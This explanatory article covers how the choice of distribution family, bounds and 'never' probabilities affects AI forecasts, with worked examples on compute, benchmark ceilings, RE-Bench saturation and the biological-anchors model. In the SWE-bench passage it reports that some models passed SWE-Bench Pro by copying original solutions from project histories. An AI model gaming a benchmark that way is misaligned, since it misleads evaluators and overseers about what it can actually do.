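Some AI forecasters think the choice of distribution family matters little, and guess that even the best possible forecast would beat a simple curve by only one or two bits of log score. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast that scores one bit higher gave the outcome twice the probability.

The compute example supports them by a wide margin. The example divides the possible outcomes into five ranges, with boundaries at the three percentiles and at 10³¹ FLOP. If the logistic version is exactly right and the forecaster uses the two-piece normal, the average loss is 0.017 bits per forecast. At that rate, the expected evidence would reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right curve after about 260 independent forecasts. Even if the Cauchy version were right, the average loss would be only 0.19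 bits.

These averages are small because 90% of outcomes fall in the first three ranges, and each of those ranges has the same probability under every curve. If the outcome lands between the 90th percentile and 10³¹ FLOP, the two-piece normal scores 0.15 bits better than the logistic version. It scores 2.6 bits worse if the outcome exceeds 10³¹ FLOP, which happens only about once in 90 forecasts.

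A planner's losses can be concentrated in those rare cases. Suppose a run above 10³¹ FLOP would cause $100 billion of damage unless somebody had prepared for it, and preparing costs $500 million. The expected damage without preparation is $180 million under the two-piece normal, so preparing isn't worth the money, but it is $1.1 billion under the logistic version, so preparing is well worth it. The two curves lead to opposite decisions even though their average scores differ by only a fiftieth of a bit.

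How much the tail matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. In a forecasting contest, a better median will improve the score more than a better tail, and time spent comparing distribution families is largely wasted. The tail matters a great deal for a decision about extreme outcomes, and a good average score is almost no evidence that the tail is right, as the experiments by Bandy and colleagues also suggested.

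### Leaving the tail unstated

If neither the percentiles nor the score can identify the tail, a forecaster may prefer not to specify it. Mitchell and Weale develop this option in *Censored Density Forecasts* (2022). A censored density forecast gives a full curve for a central region, usually 90% of the probability, and specifies only how much probability lies outside it. Mitchell and Weale point out that the Bank of England's fan charts were always forecasts of this kind, and that most of the researchers who tested them wrongly treated the two-piece normal as describing the outer 10% as well.

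The central region is the shortest range that holds the required probability. For the two-piece compute forecast, it runs from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 4.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The remaining 10% is split unevenly, with 3.3% below the range and 6.7% above it. The forecaster thus keeps the skew without claiming how far outside the range the outcome might fall.

An estimate of such a curve from past errors should take into account which errors are extreme, but not their exact sizes. The boundaries of the central region depend on the curve itself, so standard maximum-likelihood estimation fails. It can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking the central region around a single observation. Mitchell and Weale instead fix the boundaries, fit the curve, recalculate the boundaries from the fitted curve, and repeat until the boundaries stop changing.

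They tested the method on artificial errors. The central 90% came from a two-piece t with five degrees of freedom, and the rest were outliers from an unrelated distribution. With 1,000 errors, the censored method estimated about four degrees of freedom. A fit to all the data estimated about two, because it thickened the whole curve to fit the outliers. With only 40 errors, as many as the Bank of England uses, the censored method sometimes produced absurd estimates of the skew.

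On real forecasts of economic growth, the censored curves changed much less than ordinary ones after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and they outperformed the Bank's own published forecasts. But the central region gave little information about tail weight. In samples as long as the British record of 84 quarterly errors, the researchers could reject a normal curve only if the estimated degrees of freedom were 2.7 or lower. A normal centre is therefore compatible with many different tails, even with far more data than forecasters of frontier compute have.

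A censored forecast can still be tested against outcomes. If 20% of outcomes land outside a 90% region, the region was too narrow, and if they all land above it, the forecaster also misjudged the split between above and below. The forecast can't be tested on how far outside the region outcomes land, because it makes no prediction about that.

That restraint makes the forecast less useful to anyone who has to prepare for the surprise. The censored compute forecast puts the chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP between 0 and 6.7%, which covers every curve in the comparison. For the planner with the $500 million precaution, the expected damage could be anywhere from zero to $6.7 billion, so the planner would need another basis for the decision, such as an explicit surge scenario or an estimate of how much power and how many chips a run of 10³¹ FLOP would need.

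## What changes when the quantity has a floor or a ceiling?

Values beyond a hard bound have zero probability. A benchmark score, for example, can never exceed 100%, whereas training compute has no hard ceiling, only supply limits that can move. But distributions with the same bound, fitted to the same percentiles, can assign very different probabilities to outcomes just inside that bound.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with a median of 32% and a 90th percentile of 55%, and wants to know the chance of a score of at least 94%. The 32% is a real forecast and the 94% is a real result, but the 55% is illustrative.

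The normal distribution through those two points has a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. It gives a probability of 0.03% to scores of at least 94%, but 3.7% to scores below zero. The lognormal through the same points gives no probability to scores below zero and 0.54% to scores of at least 94%, but about two thirds of that 0.54% is for scores above 100%, which are impossible.

### Cutting off the curve or piling it up

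Truncation keeps the part of the curve between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, and rescales it. If the original curve has density f and cumulative distribution F, the truncated density is

f(x) / (F(b) − F(a)) for x between a and b,

and the value with probability p below it is

x = F⁻¹( F(a) + p(F(b) − F(a)) ).

The rescaling moves every percentile. Truncating the normal at 0 and 100% raises its median from 32% to 32.8%, so a forecaster who wants to keep the stated percentiles has to refit the curve. After truncation, a normal centred on 30.9% with a standard deviation of 18.4 points matches the stated median and 90th percentile, and gives a 0.023% chance of a score of at least 94%.

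Truncation distorts a distribution more when its centre is close to the bound. A normal distribution centred on 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points has 16% of its probability above 100%. Truncation spreads that 16% over the possible scores, which lowers the median from 90% to 88%.

The alternative is to pile the excess probability up at the bound. If Y is the normal quantity, the forecast becomes

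score = min(100%, max(0, Y)).

The median stays at 90%, and the forecast gives a 16% chance of scoring exactly 100%. The two methods differ most near the ceiling. The chance of scoring at least 99% is 3% with truncation and 18% when the probability above 100% is placed at exactly 100%.

Putting a pile of probability on the bound only makes sense if the outcome can land exactly there. On most tests, even a very strong model would struggle to get a perfect score. The main set of FrontierMath problems has 295 questions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A model with a 99% chance of solving each question would have only a 5% chance of solving them all, and any mistake in the answer key would make a perfect score even less likely.

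The share of coding tasks that AI can automate is a better candidate for a lump of probability at the bound. Lifland and colleagues model this share as an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%. They consider it unrealistic that humans would always remain better at some important coding tasks, as a curve levelling off at exactly 100% would imply. Their curve reaches 100% at a definite time, and the share stays at 100% from then on. A forecast for a date near that time should therefore put a lump of probability on exactly 100%.

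### A truncated lognormal in practice

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. One input is the largest model's share of all compute used to train released models each year. This share cannot exceed 1, but Kumar and Manning draw it from a lognormal, which has no upper limit. They redraw any value below 0.05 or above 0.5.

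The lognormal is centred at 0.158, halfway between the two cut-offs on a log scale. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the distance between them, or 0.576 in natural logarithms. A share of 1 is therefore ln(1/0.158)/0.576 = 3.2 standard deviations above the centre. Without truncation, the lognormal would put 0.07% of its probability on impossible shares above 1, or about one draw in 1,500.

Impossible values were rare even before truncation. Kumar and Manning cut the lognormal off two standard deviations from the centre on either side, which removes 4.6% of the draws, nearly all of them possible values. In their data, one model used about 78% of the training compute for 2018. They set that year aside as an outlier, and their truncated distribution gives a share that large zero probability. The untruncated lognormal gives a 0.3% probability of a share at least that large.

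The floor matters more than the ceiling because a fixed compute budget allows more models when each one is smaller. In Kumar and Manning's example, there can be about 56 models in each size class if the largest model takes 5% of the budget, but only about 5 if it takes 50%. As that share approaches zero, the number of models grows without limit. Their floor of 5% is half the lowest share they found in the data, which was 10% in 2024, and it strongly affects the upper end of their forecast.

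The forecast uses a lognormal distribution because it favours small shares, which fits the expectation that more developers will train models at the largest scale. With a uniform distribution over the same range, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 fell from 165 to 137, or 17%, but the 95th percentile fell only from 306 to 287, or 6%. The 95th percentile probably moved less because both distributions have the same floor.

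### Curves made for a bounded range

Some families end at the bounds by construction. The best known is the beta distribution, with density

f(x) = xᵅ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β) for x between 0 and 1,

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 100%. A larger β leaves less probability near 1. Perepolkin and colleagues cite proofs that exactly one beta passes through any two percentiles, though finding it takes a numerical search. For the example it has α = 2.71 and β = 5.40.

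The triangular distribution, which is popular in finance, is less flexible. With bounds of 0 and 100% and a median of 32%, it puts 22% of its probability above 55%, so it can't match this forecast.

The logit-normal distribution assumes that the score's logit, or log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), is normally distributed. The logit stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The median score of 32% becomes −0.754, and the 90th percentile of 55% becomes 0.201. The gap of 0.954 equals 1.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.745. A score of 94% becomes 2.752, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the median.

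Other symmetric curves can replace the normal on the logit scale. With a logistic curve, the scale s is 0.954/ln 9 = 0.434, and

P(score ≥ 94%) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.505/0.434)) = 0.03%,

where 3.505 is the distance from 32% to 94% in log-odds. Student's t and the Cauchy make the tails heavier still.

The table compares distribution families fitted to the same two points. Its second column shows how the probability of landing within a small distance d of the ceiling falls as d shrinks.

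| Curve through 32% and 55% | Chance of landing within d of the ceiling | At least 94% | At least 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | d | 0.023% | 0.008% |
| Beta | dᵝ, here d⁵·⁴ | 0.0004% | 0.00001% |
| Logit-normal | Faster than any power of d | 0.0001% | 0.0000007% |
| Logit-logistic | d¹ᐟˢ, here d²·³ | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| Logit-t, ν = 3 | 1/(ln 1/d)³ | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| Logit-Cauchy | 1/(ln 1/d) | 2.8% | 2.3% |

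The logit-Cauchy assigns about 22,000 times as much probability to a score of at least 94% as the logit-normal does. This gap is far larger than the one in the earlier compute comparison, partly because 94% is so far into the tail.

A truncated normal has a positive density all the way to the 100% ceiling, so the last percentage point has about 0.002% of the probability. The beta's density falls to zero at the ceiling as a power of the distance to it. The logit-normal's density falls faster still, because each halving of that distance adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds, and a normal density falls by a larger factor with each further step.

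In the t and Cauchy versions, the density falls toward each bound, then rises without limit right next to it. The logit-Cauchy puts 1.8% of its probability above 99% and 2.6% below 1%. This is almost a lump of probability at each bound, so the distribution suits only forecasters who expect the benchmark to be either solved or untouched.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a much simpler safeguard. To prevent extreme scores, the forecasting platform adds a uniform layer, with a hundredth of the density of a flat forecast, to every forecast of a continuous quantity. If the question's range is 0 to 100%, the layer alone puts a 0.06% probability on the top six percentage points, nearly 500 times what the logit-normal puts there.

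### Adding a third percentile

The bounded Johnson-based distribution takes three percentiles and two bounds. Perepolkin and colleagues give its formula, which for a quantity between 0 and 1 is

x = Φ( ξ + λ sinh(δ(z + γ)) ), with z = Φ⁻¹(u).

The outer Φ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the four constants can be calculated directly from the percentiles. If the forecaster adds a 10th percentile of 14%, the formula becomes x = Φ(0.126 + 3.28 sinh(0.140(z − 1.28))).

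One example uses food-safety experts' percentile estimates for the share of fruit carrying a citrus pest. The Johnson-based curve matches three of the five percentiles exactly, while a beta distribution only comes close to them.

The bounded metalog uses a metalog for the log-odds:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − 0.5)L, with L = ln(u/(1 − u)).

For the same three percentiles, a₁ = −0.754, a₂ = 0.459 and a₃ = −0.061. As with the unbounded metalog, the forecaster has to check that the result is valid.

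The Johnson-based curve gives scores of at least 94% a probability of 0.0009%, and the metalog gives 0.028%. If the forecaster lowers only the 10th percentile, from 14% to 10%, the Johnson-based probability rises sixfold, to 0.005%, while the metalog's falls to 0.018%. A changed opinion about low scores should have little effect on the chance of a very high one, but these formulas link the two, in opposite directions. Someone who cares about the upper tail should recheck it after changing any of the lower percentiles.

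### Was the family wrong, or the percentiles?

If the score is 94%, the forecaster may have chosen the wrong distribution family, set the median too low, or made the range too narrow. The next table shows how much each of these matters.

| Chance of at least 94% | Median 32%, 90th percentile 55% | Median 32%, 90th percentile 70% | Median 50%, 90th percentile 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 0.009% |
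| Beta | 0.0004% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Logit-logistic | 0.03% | 0.8% | 0.17% |
| Logit-Cauchy | 2.8% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Raising the 90th percentile from 55% to 70% multiplies the logit-normal's probability by 2,000. It also makes the choice of distribution family matter much less, since the highest probability is then only 19 times the lowest. In the last column, the median is 18 points higher and the spread in log-odds is nearly the same, which multiplies the logit-normal's probability by 75.

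The percentiles therefore deserve at least as much attention as the family, and doubt about them can raise the probability of extreme values as much as a heavier-tailed family would. Suppose the forecaster keeps the logit-normal but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the 90th percentile should have been 70%. The chance of a value of at least 94% becomes 0.025%, about the same as if they had switched to the logit-logistic.

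We need a long series of forecasts, not just a single result of 94%, to tell which mistake the forecaster made. If the medians are right, about half the outcomes will fall above them. If the spreads are also right, about a tenth will fall above the 90th percentiles. The distribution family is clearly wrong only if both of these hold and the outcomes above the 90th percentiles are still too far out. Checking this takes many forecasts, because 50 would produce only about five outcomes above the 90th percentile.

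### From compute to score

There is a substantive reason to work in log-odds. Suppose the score p rises with compute along an S-shaped logistic curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(c − c₅₀),

where c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, c₅₀ is the level at which the model scores 50%, and k sets the steepness. A forecaster whose uncertainty about c is normal then has a logit-normal forecast of the score.

For example, if k is 2, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4. If the 10th and 90th percentiles of compute are half an order of magnitude below and above the median, the forecast is symmetric in log-odds, with its 10th and 90th percentiles each one unit from the median.

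| Median score | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Points below the median | Points above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 23.2% | 6.1 | 13.2 |
| 30% | 13.6% | 53.8% | 16.4 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 70% | 46.2% | 86.4% | 23.8 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 96.1% | 13.2 | 6.1 |

The skew reverses at 50%, although the forecaster's uncertainty about compute never changes. For a symmetric range of δ either side in log-odds, the ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap is

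((1 − p)eᵟ + p) / ((1 − p) + peᵟ).

The ratio of the interval's upper side to its lower side is 2.2 for the 10% row, exactly 1 for the 50% row and 0.46 for the 90% row. A forecaster who always makes the upper side longer will be wrong for any benchmark that models have half solved.

If the uncertainty is wide enough, a logit-normal forecast has two peaks. With a median of 50%, this happens once the standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.41, in log-odds. With a k of 2, that corresponds to 0.71 orders of magnitude of compute, slightly less than the standard deviation in the two-piece forecast for early 2028. The two most likely scores are then one below 50% and one above it, and the median is less likely than either.

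The steepness, k, is also uncertain, and this can skew the forecast even in log-odds. Suppose a model now scores 10%, compute might grow by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and k might be 1, 2 or 3. The gain in log-odds is the product of compute growth and k. If both are low, the gain is 0.5 and the score rises to 15%. In the middle case the gain is 2 and the score is 45%, and if both are high the gain is 4.5 and the score is 91%. A logit-normal centred on 45% would understate the chance of a score as high as 91%, because it is symmetric in log-odds and these gains are skewed upward.

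All this assumes that scores follow an S-curve. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) note in *Timelines Forecast* that benchmark scores often follow logistic curves over time. If log compute grows steadily, a logistic curve over time is also a logistic curve in log compute. But they were describing progress from all sources, including better algorithms, so this doesn't establish that scores would follow a logistic curve if only compute grew.

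### When the ceiling itself is uncertain

A benchmark's nominal ceiling is 100%, but its real one may be lower, because some questions are faulty and the scoring rejects correct answers to them. If c is the share of sound questions and s is the share of those that the model solves, then

measured score = c × s.

A score of 94% is impossible if c is below 94%, however good the model is.

The ceiling c can be uncertain, as it is for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cites an estimate from the benchmark's release that 7% of the problems were erroneous, which implies a ceiling of 93%. The 70% in the title is an estimate of what models of the time could collectively solve over many attempts, so it is not a ceiling for later models.

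In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were right, the ceiling was closer to 67%. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. The ceiling had therefore been far lower than the first estimate implied, and the new version raised it towards 100%.

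Before that correction, the chance of a 94% score depended heavily on whether Epoch AI would repair the test in time. A forecaster who gave this a 70% chance, and otherwise expected a ceiling of 67%, should have multiplied their probability of a model solving 94% of the sound problems by 0.7. For a model that solves 90% of the sound problems, they should have expected a score of 90% with the repair and 60% without it. That forecast has two separate humps, which no single beta or logit-normal distribution that peaks near 90% can represent.

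Ignoring a low ceiling also distorts the trend. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the coding benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. These tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the real ceiling was at most about 84%.

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like slow progress. With a ceiling of 100%, this is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. But the models could pass only 83.6% of the tasks. With that as the ceiling, the scores become 89.6% and 96.8%, and the gain is 1.25, more than three times as large.

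Models can sometimes score above a ceiling of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports similar flaws in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped that benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A model that copies the original solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. A forecaster should therefore leave some probability above the ceiling that an audit implies.

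### The disputed ceiling of RE-Bench

Some tests set no maximum score. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, a reference solution scores 1 and better solutions score higher. RE-Bench became the subject of a dispute over AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. One of the scenario's two forecasting models starts from the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, and Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

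They fitted a logistic curve to the best scores over time. If C is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the date when the score reaches half of C, the curve reaches 1.5 at

t = t₀ + (1/r) ln(1.5 / (C − 1.5)).

Lifland and Jurkovic did not know the ceiling, C, so they drew it from a normal curve centred on 2.0, with a spread (one standard deviation) of 0.25. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by only about half a year.

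In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objected that this ceiling was a guess, and that saturation would never have happened with a ceiling of 1.4. When titotal let a fitting algorithm choose the ceiling, the result put RE-Bench already near its maximum, which titotal didn't believe either. titotal argued that it is hardly ever possible to tell where an S-curve will level off from data that come before its midpoint.

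In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters replied that their remark about half a year applied only to the range of ceilings they had tested, and they edited the text to make this clear.

If the growth rate stays fixed, the formula implies that going from 0.6 to 1.5 takes 12% less time with a ceiling of 2.25 than with one of 2.0. It takes 26% longer with a ceiling of 1.75 and 65% longer with one of 1.6. With a ceiling of 1.5 or less, the quantity never reaches 1.5. Symmetric uncertainty about the ceiling therefore produces a long tail of late dates and some chance that the quantity never gets there.

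The chance of a ceiling below 1.5 is 2.3% under the forecasters' own distribution, since 1.5 is two standard deviations below 2.0. But the task-by-task estimates they drew on had an average ceiling of 1.67, and a normal distribution centred there, with the same standard deviation, would put 25% of its probability below 1.5. titotal was right that the choice of ceiling mattered a great deal, though the data can't determine which ceiling is correct. Human results do rule out a ceiling near 0.6, because about one human attempt in ten scored above 1.22, so the forecasters were sensible not to trust an unconstrained fit.

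The ceiling had little direct effect on the published forecast. titotal found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of saturation dates by judgement, and the response defended this as a deliberate adjustment. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Both used lognormals, which assign zero probability to saturation never happening.

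### Dates that may never arrive

A date forecast can include "never" as a separate lump of probability. If π is the chance that the event never happens, and G is the cumulative distribution of the date if it does, then

F(t) = (1 − π) G(t).

The p-th percentile of the whole forecast is the p/(1 − π) percentile of G, and it exists only if p is less than 1 − π.

Suppose the wait for some milestone, if it comes, is lognormal with a median of 4 years and a 90th percentile of 12. Adding a 20% chance of "never" moves the median to 5.3 years and the 75th percentile from 7.1 years to 14.9. Two forecasters who agree about when the milestone will come, if it does, can therefore publish very different upper percentiles because they disagree about the chance of "never". Reporting the probability of "never" separately helps.

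Lifland and Jurkovic took a looser approach. Lifland's overall forecast for a superhuman AI coder had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to ">2050". He originally gave 2050 as the upper end and changed it four days after publication. The ">2050" means that at least 10% of the probability lies after 2050, but it doesn't distinguish between 2051, 2200 and never.

Metaculus question writers face the same choice. For a question about a number or a date, they set a range and make each end open or closed. A closed end rules out any answer beyond it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise an open end if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside the range.

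Metaculus collects only the total probability beyond an open bound, not how that probability is distributed. If the answer falls outside the bound, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no forecast of whether the answer would cross it. A forecaster who put 20% beyond the last date gets a log score of ln 0.2, or −1.6, whether the event happens a year after that date or never. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, which announced open bounds, gave the example of a question on supersonic transport where any date after 2030 could count as "never".

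In that early version, forecasters couldn't enter the probability outside the range directly, because the platform calculated it from the tail of a symmetric logistic curve. Someone who expected an event around 2028, but gave it a 20% chance of not happening by 2030, would also have had to give it a 20% chance of happening before 2026. According to the announcement, a later update would very likely allow curves with several peaks, which would give forecasters nearly full control over that probability.

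An open end therefore makes the forecast censored, with the same drawback for planners. If the range stops at 2050 and 30% of the probability lies beyond it, that 30% could represent a long delay or a permanent failure, and the planner would have to ask a second question to find out which.

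## Which distributions have AI forecasters used, and did the choice matter?

AI forecasters have used skewed lognormals, gamma curves, ordinary lognormals and histograms of past data. In the five cases below, changing the distribution family usually affected the result less than moving the curve's centre, widening it, or giving a distribution to an input that had none.

### A mixture of biological anchors

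Much of the debate about AI timelines in the early 2020s centered on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report estimated how much compute training a "transformative" AI would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that much. "Transformative" here means roughly that the AI would raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%.

The plausible requirements spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, so Cotra gave each of six hypotheses its own distribution and took a weighted average of the distributions.

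| Hypothesis | What sets the scale | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, learning over seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, learning over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
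| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, learning over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long a model has to act before it learns whether it did well. For the last 10%, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so it works as a lump of probability on "never".

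Two of the hypotheses use what Cotra calls a skew-log-normal, which is a skew-normal distribution for the logarithm of compute. The lifetime hypothesis starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra multiplied this by a factor with a median of about 1,000, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer upper tail, because the requirement could be far larger if a thousand lifetimes of computation did not suffice. The evolution hypothesis has the same spread around a median factor of 1, but a longer lower tail, because engineers can probably improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations or cleaner signals of fitness.

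An ordinary lognormal with the same median and spread would give a 2.3% chance that the evolution factor is below 10⁻¹⁰ and the same chance that it is above 10¹⁰. With a strong downward skew (α = −4, for illustration), these chances become 5.2% and 0.05%. The skew adds 2.9 percentage points to the chance of low requirements, which make an early arrival possible. Because the hypothesis has a weight of only 10%, this adds 0.3 points to the whole mixture.

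The weights had more influence. If we treat each hypothesis as a single value at its median, the mixture's median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the medium horizon to the short one lowers that median tenfold, to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

### A cut-off that fades out

Cotra also treated the fact that nobody had yet built a transformative AI as evidence against low compute requirements. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Companies would probably have spent far more if they had expected large profits, so even a requirement slightly above 10²³ FLOP seemed unlikely.

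Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, left those above 10²⁷ alone, and multiplied the density in between by

w(C) = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 4.

A requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps half its density, and one of 10²⁶ keeps three quarters. She then rescaled each curve to total 100%. This is a gentler form of truncation, suited to evidence that weakens gradually rather than ending at a sharp cutoff.

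The cut-off removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% under each of the others. A symmetric lognormal with a median of 10²⁷ FLOP and a spread of five orders of magnitude would have lost 35%, so the lifetime curve's upward skew reduced the loss by only about five percentage points. The form of the cut-off mattered more, since a hard cut on the same symmetric curve removes 21% if placed at 10²³ FLOP and half if placed at 10²⁷.

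In a mixture, the weights on the hypotheses need updating as well as the curves. If a hypothesis put 30% of its probability on excluded values, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by the remaining 70%, then rescales all the weights to sum to 100%. Suppose the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses began with weights of 10% and 20%, and the others lost 2% of their probability. The lifetime weight would fall to 7.5% and the short-horizon weight to 19.2%. Cotra made this correction by judgement when she chose the weights in the table.

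### The growth rates that had no distribution

The forecast's median arrival date was in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed.

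The 1.3 figure rested mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which researchers measured how much less compute later models needed to match a 2012 result. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, reaching a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the estimates.

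The forecast used an elaborate distribution for the requirement but single values for the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised this choice, which made the forecast overconfident. To see the effect, suppose the distance follows a normal distribution with a mean of twelve orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 3.5, and consider the chance of covering it by 2030.

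| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Normal distance, growth fixed at 3.6-fold | 3.3% |
| Student t distance (ν = 3, same 10th and 90th percentiles), growth fixed at 3.6-fold | 5.0% |
| Normal distance, 25% chance that growth is 10.7-fold | 10% |

A heavier tail on the requirement raises the chance by half. A one-in-four chance of the growth rate that actually occurred triples it.

### Three values for every input

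In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach with a model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its code, *Full Takeoff Model*, can run with "aggressive", "best guess" or "conservative" inputs. It can also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive labour is 2045.

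Three values do not determine a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster takes 10³⁰, 10³⁶ and 10⁴² FLOP as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the training requirement. The median is Davidson's, and the outer values are illustrative.

| Curve through the three values | Chance of less than 10³³ FLOP | Chance of less than 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on each side of the median | 28% | 0% |
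| Normal | 21% | 1.4% |
| Laplace | 16% | 2.3% |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 16% | 2.6% |

The curves with the heaviest tails give the lowest probability between the stated values. The curves can differ more there when the outer values are the 5th and 95th percentiles than when they are the 10th and 90th. A forecaster who adopts a heavier tail to be cautious about early arrival could therefore lower the probability of a moderately early one.

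Moving the centre has a much larger effect. If the median of the normal curve falls from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP with no change in width, the chance of a requirement below 10²⁸ rises from 1.4% to 21%. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a run that changes only the distribution for the training requirement, making it more aggressive. According to a comment on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, this run has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and gives about a 28% chance of full automation before 2030 and a median date of late 2033, some eleven years earlier than the standard run.

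The comment contrasts this 28% with the 2% that the essay's author gave for transformative AI by then. The author's distribution for the compute requirement had a median of 10³² FLOP, ten times the comment's 10³¹, and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the 2% came entirely from the lower tail of the author's distribution, lowering the median to 10³¹ would raise that probability only to about 4%. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from other factors, such as how fast compute grows, how much AI speeds up research, or differences between the two milestones.

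### Gamma curves for the expert survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would reach various milestones. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave probabilities for three fixed years. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the cumulative distributions.

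A gamma distribution cannot go below zero, which suits a waiting time, and has an exponential upper tail. It has only two parameters, so it can generally match two answers but not three. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which refitted the 2023 data, the survey team gave no reason for choosing the gamma.

The choice of distribution hardly matters for a typical respondent. In 2023, respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve through the last two has a 10th percentile of about 5.5 years, close to the median answer of 5.

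Other fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the event would occur within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that the fit multiplied the odds by 777.

Much of the blame lies with the rule for choosing the best fit. Write pᵢ for a stated probability and qᵢ for the fitted one. The survey team minimised the squared error,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

which treats a difference of five percentage points as equally bad anywhere between 0 and 100%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss,

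−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)],

which penalises a fitted probability much more heavily when it is wrongly close to 0 or 1.

Suppose one fit matches a respondent's 10% and 50% exactly but gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90%, while another misses all three by six points, giving 16%, 56% and 84%. Squared error slightly favors the first fit, at 0.0100 against 0.0108. Log loss strongly favors the second, which exceeds the loss of a perfect fit by only 0.037, compared with 0.53 for the first. The second fit is clearly closer to what the respondent believed.

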